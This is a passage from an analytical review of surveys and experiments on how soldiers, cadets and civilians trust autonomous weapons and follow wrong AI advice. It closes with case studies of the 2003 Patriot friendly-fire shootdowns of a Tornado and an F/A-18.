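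Willingness to deploy changes most between the second and third robots, when the machine begins to make decisions about force. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" of the cadets would be unwilling to deploy with the fully autonomous robot, but their figures do not support this. The unwilling made up 41.9 per cent of navy trainees, 48.2 per cent of army trainees and 50 per cent of air force trainees, or about 47 per cent overall when weighted by group size. Galliott and Wyatt may have counted unsure cadets as opponents, since they include them among those who "expressed discomfort" in a footnote on the third robot. A majority is plausible if the unsure are added, but those cadets had not said they were unwilling.

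The differences between services are small. Given the likely size of each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the navy and the air force nearly one time in ten. The navy trainees were also more often uncertain about the third and fourth robots, so their lower rate of refusal may reflect indecision more than enthusiasm. Army cadets were more likely to reject the third robot (14 per cent, against 7.8 in the navy and 9.3 in the air force). That gap is less likely to be due to chance, although it is one of many comparisons that Galliott and Wyatt could have picked out. They doubt that service culture can fully explain such differences, because the cadets had done most of their training together.

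The survey also asked the cadets which risks and benefits mattered to them. Over 86 per cent considered targeting accuracy an important risk factor, 83 per cent safety, 75.5 per cent loss of human control and 59.4 per cent accountability. Between 83 and 89 per cent considered it important that robots could reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians, but less than 12 per cent considered it important to reduce harm to enemy combatants. Only 26.5 per cent thought lower costs important, though planners often cite savings as a reason to buy such systems. These priorities resemble those of the American war college officers, whose trust depended heavily on precision and civilian deaths.

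*Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, 2025) also draws on a survey of cadets at the academy. The chapter seems to use the same data, so it is probably not an independent result.

### Officers in other countries

Studies of officers in other countries give little basis for ranking countries by trust. Miron and co-authors (2025), whose research Lushenko cites, studied senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. These officers considered much the same factors as the American officers, but overall trust could still differ between the two countries.

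Finnish researchers surveyed students on the General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and again in 2025. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, they report that the officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks, provided that a human stayed "on the loop". Taken literally, this condition is fairly weak, because the machine acts unless someone stops it. The researchers asked what was acceptable, and military necessity influenced the answers most, so the results are closer to a measure of support than of trust.

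Lushenko cites Verdiesen (2017), on the Netherlands, as an example of research claiming that service members defer uncritically to machines. Lushenko's own results contradict that claim, because the war college officers adjusted their trust to the features of each system. The contradiction may be weak evidence about Dutch and American soldiers, since Lushenko is comparing a questionnaire about imagined systems with a claim about how people behave. Lushenko also cites Lee and Zo (2017), on South Korea, but for the role of service members in testing and managing military technology, not for any finding about South Koreans' trust in it.

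### Soldiers who handled the weapons

Most of these respondents were judging machines they had never used. The US Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey instead questioned soldiers during exercises with armed drones and four-legged robots carrying guns. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry. (The Mezzacappa and colleagues abstract gives "over 80", apparently because it leaves out a demonstration and a live-fire event, which together account for 34.)

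The researchers wanted a new questionnaire because the existing ones had mostly been tried on civilians or on young personnel with little field experience. They consulted experts at West Point, including a major and a sergeant first class, and wrote questions that compared the AI with a "battle buddy". They asked soldiers whether it would stay concealed, give proper covering fire, watch a flank and avoid shooting friendly troops, and whether it could carry out an order to kill without constant supervision. Soldiers answered through five-point ratings, true-or-false items and short written responses.

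Mezzacappa and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Data from 67 soldiers at three of the events produced four groups. One was about following the mission plan and functioning properly, another about danger or negligence, and a third about how the device compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but these had negative loadings, meaning that higher scores on the questions went with lower scores on the factor. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

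They are right to be cautious, although the negative sign may matter less than they suggest, since the direction of a factor is arbitrary in this kind of analysis. A bigger problem is that 67 people is a small sample for identifying four factors, even if some of them answered more than once.

The article reports no trust scores, so it does not show whether handling the weapons made soldiers trust them more. Equipment problems at the live-fire event illustrate why it might not have. The drone exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators managed to align its sights and complete a round of practice.

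A companion study, *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), asked soldiers what they wanted from such weapons. Between December 2023 and September 2024, the researchers gave four questionnaires to over 130 soldiers, most of them American, at exercises and online. Answers ranged from never using a lethal autonomous weapon to letting the AI identify, target and engage by itself. The soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and detecting targets. They expected autonomous weapons to make a unit more lethal and reduce its workload, but did not regard them as teammates or substitutes for human fighters.

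Many of the soldiers' requests, such as ruggedness, battery life and ease of use, would apply to any weapon. Three were specific to AI. Soldiers wanted the weapon to tell targets from non-targets accurately, to show its status and how it had reached its output, and to let operators keep control throughout an attack, including an emergency stop. They also asked for its record in similar missions and for tests by outsiders with no stake in the results. Some said they would have to stay near the machine and watch it more closely to be sure it was working, so it would save less labour than intended.

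The soldiers' standards depended on the question. In written answers they wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 per cent for friendly forces and civilians. In another questionnaire, 22 soldiers said how confident the AI would have to be before they acted on its output, and their answers averaged only 70 to 80 per cent. The two standards may be compatible, because the second questionnaire covered several phases of an attack, and acting on a doubtful detection is less serious if the next step is to look again. But the authors acknowledge that 22 people are too few to set a threshold for a weapon. They also regret not distinguishing more clearly between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems, since many of the answers could depend on that distinction.

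### The public in nine countries

In January 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) designed the questions for their paper *Beyond Killer Robots*. Respondents said how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, which combined two levels of lethality with three degrees of automation.

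| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-lethal** | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

Respondents found non-lethal uses more appropriate than lethal ones, and their support fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. The six uses differ in other ways too. An evacuation route, for instance, may be popular because it saves lives, whether a person or the AI is in charge. The first two columns are hard to tell apart, since a person decides what to do with the AI's output in both. The low support for the last use is easier to interpret,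 because only that description explicitly removes the human.

People who thought AI was good for society were the most supportive of its military uses, followed by those with more hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for support of the fully autonomous lethal weapon. Jungherr and colleagues were surprised that people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. They suggest that some of these people regard military AI as dangerous but necessary. Alternatively, some people may give high ratings to most survey statements, which would raise their scores for both perceived risk and support.

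The authors describe the differences between countries as moderate. They also tested whether people in different countries use the rating scales the same way. The combined score for all six uses failed the strictest version of this test, so a higher national average on it may not mean greater support. Separate scores for lethal and non-lethal uses passed, so they can be compared across countries.

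Two Australian surveys allow a rough comparison between civilians and future officers. In a 2019 poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 59 per cent of 1,000 Australians opposed autonomous weapons, while roughly 47 per cent of cadets that year were unwilling to deploy with one. But the campaign asked about the weapons in general, and Galliott and Wyatt asked about serving beside them. This difference in wording can easily matter more than the 12-point gap. In a 2016 study by Horowitz that Galliott and Wyatt cite, opposition among Americans fell from 48 to 27 per cent when autonomous weapons were described as protecting US soldiers and working better than remote-controlled ones.

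### Which differences hold up

Differences within a study are more reliable than differences between studies, because each study's researchers asked the same kind of people the same question. The table shows how much else varies between studies.

| Study | Date | Respondents | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macdonald and Schneider | 2014–15 | About 450 US air controllers and observers | Crewed aircraft or drone |
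| Galliott and Wyatt | 2019 | Over 800 Australian cadets | Willingness to deploy with robots |
| Lushenko | 2023 | Nearly 100 senior US officers | Trust in a described system |
| Mezzacappa and colleagues | 2023–24 | Over 130 soldiers, mostly US | Features and uses of autonomous weapons |
| Jungherr and colleagues | 2026 | 9,000 civilians in nine countries | Appropriateness of military uses |

The best-supported difference is between kinds of machine. Australian cadets, American officers and civilians in nine countries were all less favourable to machines that could use force without a person deciding. The surveys differed widely in their questions, dates and samples, so these are unlikely to explain the shared pattern. The air controllers' stronger preference for crewed aircraft when friendly troops were at risk is also a difference within one survey, but the sample was unrepresentative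 and all the aircraft, crewed or not, had human pilots.

Differences between groups of people are much less certain. In one survey, 47 per cent of Australian cadets said they would refuse to deploy with a fully autonomous robot, while American war college officers in another rated such systems slightly above neutral. The reason could be nationality, age, four years of technical progress, or that one survey asked about deploying with a robot and the other asked officers to rate a description of one. Separating these explanations would require giving the same questionnaire to cadets, sergeants and colonels in several countries at about the same time.

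The choice of countries also matters for deterrence. The military respondents in these surveys came mostly from the United States and countries aligned with it. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed civilians in China, but civilians' views are weak evidence of whether Chinese crews would leave an automated weapon switched on.

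## Experiments on whether soldiers follow wrong machine advice

To find out whether soldiers follow a machine's wrong advice, which surveys cannot show, researchers give people a task, offer them advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it. Few of these experiments have used military participants, and most of those participants were cadets.

### The aircraft-identification task

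Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, designed a task that resembles a small part of an air-defence operator's job. In 2022, 9,000 adults took part, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The task has five steps:

1. Respondents learn to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
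2. They practise on five aircraft, with no time limit, and find out after each one whether they were right.
3. They then identify ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In the first five rounds the features are partly hidden, but a careful respondent can still work out the answer. In the last five, one feature is hidden completely.
4. After each answer, a "team member" gives an opinion. This adviser is either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and has either "undergone extensive testing and training" or is still being tested.
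5. Respondents see their first answer again and either keep it or change it.

The survey software randomly chose the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct. In about one round in nine, no advice arrived and respondents could not change their answer. In the other rounds, the advice was right half the time on average, however well tested the adviser was said to be. Respondents did not know this, but anyone who could identify aircraft correctly more than half the time would have done best by ignoring the advice.

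The main measure is switching, meaning that the second answer differs from the first. Respondents switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice.

### The knowledge curve

Horowitz and Kahn expected switching to follow a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that people with no background in AI would be wary of its advice, people with a little would rely on it too much, and people with a lot would know when to question it. They measured background on an index from 0 to 1 that combined a short quiz, exposure to the topic, and experience with programming and AI applications.

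The results had roughly the predicted shape. The estimated rate of switching after advice from the AI was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as slight algorithm aversion, then automation bias, then a levelling off as people learn to rely on AI about as much as they should.

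The curve is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who drops a wrong answer after good advice is using the machine well, but raises the curve as much as someone who drops a right answer. In a more direct analysis in the paper's appendix, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased.

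The right-hand end of the curve is also based on very few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on the index, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The paper's regression gives the 16 per cent figure only for a score of 1.0, and nobody scored above 0.9. At the highest scores anyone achieved, it predicts about 19 per cent, almost the same as at the lowest scores. The pattern is therefore a hump about five percentage points high, with nearly level ends.

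### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025, all taking a compulsory course on international relations. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The paper reports that cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, and that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Both comparisons use only the five easier rounds, in which respondents could have worked out the answer themselves.

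The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a trial. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easy rounds should have included it. The paper's total is 516. For the civilians, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the paper's total is 1,592. Both totals are close to the estimates, so they must include the rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could follow wrong advice. The table shows how the error rate changes when these rounds are removed.

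| Rounds counted | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easy rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Only those with wrong advice (about half) | 20 of 258 (8%) | 143 of 796 (18%) |
| Only those in which wrong advice contradicted a right first answer (rough estimate) | 20 of 199 (10%) | 143 of 414 (35%) |

The middle row agrees with the paper's own regression, which covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The regression predicts an error rate of 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). Cadets therefore followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, which is twice the headline figure but less than half the civilian rate.

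The bottom row is closest to what most people mean by automation bias, because it leaves out rounds in which the respondent and the AI made the same mistake. Its figures are calculated as if first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets got 77 per cent right and civilians 52 per cent.

### Why the rejection rates are misleading

The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. According to the paper, the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, but the counts are too high for that. Cadets had about 258 easy rounds with right advice, and the paper reports 229 rejections. If the AI had contradicted the cadet in all 229, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong almost 90 per cent of the time, even though they had got 77 per cent right in practice. The count must include many rounds in which the cadet was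 right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the same answer.

With this way of counting, almost any group would have a rejection rate a little under 50 per cent. The advice was right in about half the rounds, and both groups seldom switched, so nearly all of those rounds counted as rejections. The similar rates therefore do not show that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms, and they do not support the paper's finding that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

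A fairer measure would include only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer. If practice scores reliably indicate how often first answers were wrong, there were about 59 such rounds for cadets and 382 for civilians. Subtracting the reported rejections from the rounds with correct advice suggests that cadets switched in about 29 of them and civilians in about 78. By these estimates, cadets rejected roughly half of the corrections and civilians roughly 80 per cent.

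These estimates are very rough, especially for the cadets, who could easily have had ten more or ten fewer rounds with right advice by chance. But they point towards what Kahn and colleagues originally predicted, that cadets would be less averse to algorithms than civilians. Kahn and colleagues took their results as evidence against that prediction. The estimates also suggest that cadets were not simply stubborn, since about 29 of their 49 switches corrected a mistake, compared with about 78 of the civilians' 221.

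### Training, selection or skill

The cadets' lower error rate is probably real, but its cause is much less clear. Defense One reported in its headline that West Pointers "can be trained" to evaluate AI better, but the experiment did not test training. The authors say that the academy's teaching appears to help but that they cannot prove it. West Point chooses its students carefully, so the cadets might have done just as well on the day they arrived. Testing new cadets and repeating the test with the same cadets two years later would help to separate the effect of teaching from that of selection.

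Skill at the task is another possible cause. Civilians identified 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, even with no time limit. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, and it makes sense to take it from an AI that has supposedly been tested extensively. Some of what the study counts as automation bias may therefore be a reasonable response to not recognising the aircraft. A large gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of its effect.

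The civilians also came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy, where 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey. The three years between the surveys matter too. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that most people's understanding of AI had not changed much by 2025. The first argument is convincing, but the second is less so because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and people may since have become readier to accept an AI's advice or quicker to doubt it.

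Knowledge of AI does not explain the gap well. Cadets scored 0.41 on the background index and civilians 0.25, and the proposed explanation is that cadets' greater knowledge brings them closer to accurate calibration. But in the regression behind this explanation, reliance peaks at an index score of about 0.42, so the average cadet would be close to the point of greatest reliance. (The two papers weight the index slightly differently, but this changes the cadets' score only a little.) In the West Point regression, AI background had no significant effect on following wrong advice.

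Cadets responded more than civilians to what they were told about the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested, while civilians switched about equally often (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). These rates are doubtful, because a summary table in the same paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high as those in the text, but the contrast between the groups is large.

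The paper connects this result to "justified confidence", the academy's term for expectations that match a system's real accuracy, but the result shows only that cadets took the description seriously. The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, and cadets had no way of finding that out. Paying attention to test results is a good habit, but it protects operators only if the results are honestly reported and apply to the conditions in which the operators are fighting.

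Whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst also made little difference. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds after advice from the AI and 6.1 per cent after advice from the analyst, while civilians switched in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. At least in this task, "automation bias" may mostly be a willingness to take advice from anyone.

The task covers only errors of commission and leaves out cases where someone misses an aircraft because the AI failed to mention it. One would expect that error from a crew watching a quiet screen for hours. Respondents were also not tired or in danger, and no one would die if they were wrong.

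### When people cannot check the advice

In the easier rounds of the aircraft task, respondents could compare the picture with a guide. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants no way to check. The participants played the operator of an armed drone. They were 135 people from a university sample and 423 people online, not soldiers.

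In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that a mistake could kill children. The robot told participants at the start that it could be wrong, but did not tell them that it would agree or disagree at random.

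| | University sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell because participants were right more often than not, so a robot that disagreed at random mostly contradicted correct answers. Participants changed their minds about firing nearly as readily, in 61.9 and 66.7 per cent of disagreements. They were less willing to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests that they took the deaths somewhat seriously.

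Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust AI. The robot deserved no trust at all, but it is less clear that the participants were being unreasonable. In the university sample, those who changed their answer had been only 49 per cent confident in it, compared with 66 per cent for those who did not, and nobody learned during the task whether they or the robot had been right. Someone who is close to guessing and believes the robot is competent should usually switch. The participants' mistake was to believe this without evidence. The experiments had no human adviser, so they do not show whether people would have given way to a confident colleague just as often.

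The machine's resemblance to a human made little difference to its influence. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than the same robot projected on a screen. In the online sample, participants changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that answered in a text box. Making a targeting aid look like a simple tool would therefore do little to prevent overtrust.

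### Australian trainees with labelled video

An Australian Army project found nearly the opposite with military participants. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 54 trainee officers in August 2024 and another 27 in September. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon covering a reconnaissance team, watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and could click a mouse to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

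In half the clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, wearing military or civilian clothes. In the others, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels imitating object-recognition software, and half of these labels were wrong. The rest had no labels. The first group ignored the labels, so the researchers darkened and blurred the footage for the second group, expecting people who could see less to rely on the labels more.

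The labels had no statistically significant effect in either group. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an article by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues on the same experiments, points out that optimists and pessimists about military AI share an untested assumption that soldiers will take notice of the AI.

This finding eases concern about automation bias, but it also casts doubt on whether the software could help. The camera had an unusual shape, and trainees often mistook it for a weapon. When the person wears military clothing and the labels are wrong, the study's model predicts that trainees make the right decision in clear footage 94 per cent of the time if the person has a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time if the person has a camera. In blurred footage, the figure for the camera is 20 per cent. The trainees were therefore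 shooting most of the people who carried cameras. Accurate labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but they made no detectable difference.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that trainees hesitated to fire. They base this on their report that, with clear footage, trainees were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent when they should have shot. This contradicts the camera result. The percentages make sense only if they measure how often each decision was right. In that case, decisions to hold fire were nearly always right and decisions to shoot were wrong almost a third of the time, which would mean that the trainees fired too readily.

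The finding that labels had no effect is also uncertain, especially for the blurred footage, where 27 trainees made only 162 decisions about each set of clips. In one comparison, removing wrong labels lowered the predicted rate of correct decisions from 87 to 70 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. An experiment this small could easily miss an effect that would matter in combat.

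The difference from Holbrook and colleagues' results is still large, and several differences in design could explain it. The trainees could see the person on the screen and had about 20 seconds to look, whereas the drone operators had to rely on a fading memory. The trainees also learned beforehand that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake. Holbrook's robot had also warned that it could be wrong, but the operators could not see its errors.

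If soldiers' deference to a system depends on whether they can see its errors, the same soldier might ignore a poor object-recognition system but defer to an equally poor system that ranks targets using intelligence the soldier never sees. Nobody has tested this by giving the same soldiers both kinds of advice.

### Moral advice and responsibility

Each trial in the experiments so far had a right answer. But many targeting decisions involve weighing a military gain against a risk to civilians, and a machine can influence those decisions without making a factual error.

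*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They made these decisions without support, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases.

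The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI, whether it was aggressive or cautious. In the difficult cases, they scored higher on an indirect measure of how strongly they felt they were causing events. They may therefore have felt in control of what happened while accepting less responsibility for it. This complicates a military's effort to ensure accountability by keeping a person in the loop, because even a cautious AI adviser seems to make that person feel less responsible.

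*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint with a similar drone task, varied time pressure and so gives some evidence on the missing stress of combat. Military cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position under high or low time pressure, and some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants chose wrongly more often with the AI's support, but time pressure did not make this worse. They felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under high time pressure, though they seem to have felt somewhat more responsible when its advice was wrong.

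The preprint weakens the common argument that operators will defer to machines mainly because they are in a hurry. It does not establish what happens in combat, where operators may also be afraid and exhausted. It also casts doubt on the idea that people will reject advice they can see is bad, because participants followed some recommendations that were meant to be obviously wrong. However, it may be harder to define an obvious error in a moral choice than in identifying a rifle in a picture.

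All these participants had only just started using the machine that advised them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work with an assistant for three months in command-and-control exercises. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. Afterwards, the cadets had to choose between five outcomes of an imaginary war, ranging from the death of all the soldiers and no civilians (6 million deaths) to the death of all the civilians and no soldiers (4 million deaths).

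After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

Months of familiarity with the robot therefore did not make it noticeably more or less persuasive than a person. But the groups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. No cadets answered three times without advice, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds simply because someone asked again. The double reversals suggest that much of the influence was shallow. Which adviser speaks last before a strike might matter more than whether that adviser is a machine.

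### Whether stated trust predicts reliance

Some of these studies also asked participants about their attitudes, and general attitudes to AI predicted behaviour poorly. West Point cadets scored 0.61 on an index of trust in AI and comparable civilians scored 0.59, yet the civilians followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Within the two groups, people with higher trust scores were not significantly more likely to follow wrong advice.

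In the larger sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with above-average trust in AI switched more often when the AI was well tested than when it was still being tested, while testing mattered less for people with lower trust. They conclude that more trusting people rely on AI more. But in their regressions the coefficient for "normalized AI sentiment" is negative, which implies the reverse unless high scores on that scale mean negative feelings.

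More specific beliefs seem more likely to explain why cadets and civilians behaved differently. Cadets who disagreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points. Among civilians, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points. These answers match the difference in behaviour much better than the overall index does, but they come from only one of seven questions, and the comparison is between groups, not individuals.

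In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. Participants in the online sample rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9, and those with a larger gap between the two ratings deferred more often. But participants gave their ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot as intelligent because they had just spent 12 trials agreeing with it.

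People are also unreliable judges of how much they rely on machine advice. For the blurred clips in the Australian study, participants said in 45 per cent of responses about wrong labels that the labels had affected their decision negatively, and in 38 per cent of responses about right labels that the labels had helped. The researchers could detect no effect on the decisions. To predict how crews will use a system, a military would probably learn more by asking them, before they start, how often they expect the system to be right at a particular task and how often they expect to be right without it. It could then plant wrong advice in an exercise and count how many crews follow it.

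## Case reports of overreliance and distrust in deployed weapon systems

Real incidents involve the fear and fatigue that experiments leave out, but investigators have to reconstruct what the machine displayed, what the crew believed and why someone fired. The best-documented cases are two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq in 2003 and the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Much less public information is available about the software that recommends targets in Gaza and Iran.

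### The Tornado, March 2003

Patriot's mission in the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. Batteries could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a US battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence:

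1. The Tornado began its descent from about 18,000 feet.
2. Its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an encrypted friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded.
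4. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

The crew acted on a wrong label, which makes this an error of commission. It is harder to judge how unreasonable their trust was, because all the information they could see matched the label. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wide view of the airspace. But the missing friend-or-foe reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises.

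The Ministry of Defence also found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. But Patriot crews had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

Accounts differ on how long the crew could have waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds for the decision, while an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to the Tornado's destruction. The three minutes include the missile's flight, so they could be consistent with the British figure of one minute. Ten seconds is hard to reconcile with either. The British figure deserves the most weight because the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides. On that figure,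 the crew had a real option to wait, which they would hardly have had with only ten seconds.

The battery's mode is also uncertain. In the British account, the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues likewise write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that a person confirmed the engagement in some of the 2003 incidents. The Defense Science Board, however, calls Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". If a person did give the order, requiring human approval did not prevent the Tornado from being shot down.

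US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and the missing codes. The two findings are compatible, since the crew could have followed rules that were themselves flawed.

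The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board thought they should have reflected what Iraq was known to have. Patriot's engagement record supports the board's view. The system engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and, in April, a US jet. That was only one for every 20,500 sorties, but it was 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft was friendly, and Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that crews who could not tell a plane from a missile needed much tighter rules.

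### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This safeguard failed on 2 April near Karbala in central Iraq, when Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

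The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account, one of two versions of what happened. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the jet was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

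In Hawley's account, the launch was unintentional and followed radar interference that produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor uses its own seeker for the final approach, and with no missile to find, it locked on to the F/A-18.

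In both versions, people believed in a missile that was not there. But in Central Command's version, more doubt about the track could have saved White. In Hawley's, the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot. A director who doubted the track but wanted to be ready could have given the same order, with the same result. Hawley's version also explains how operators could confuse a plane with a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary does not.

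The second battery's matching report should have provided little reassurance, because two radars of the same type running the same software are likely to make the same mistakes.

The Defense Science Board counts a third friendly-fire incident, in which the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they mistook for an enemy missile system. The board does not report that Patriot's software misidentified anything in that case.

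### From too much trust to too little

Hawley traces Patriot crews' trust in the system to the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was very pleased with Patriot's performance against Iraqi Scud missiles, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then reduced its crews' experience and training. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training and procedures did not reflect this, and users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

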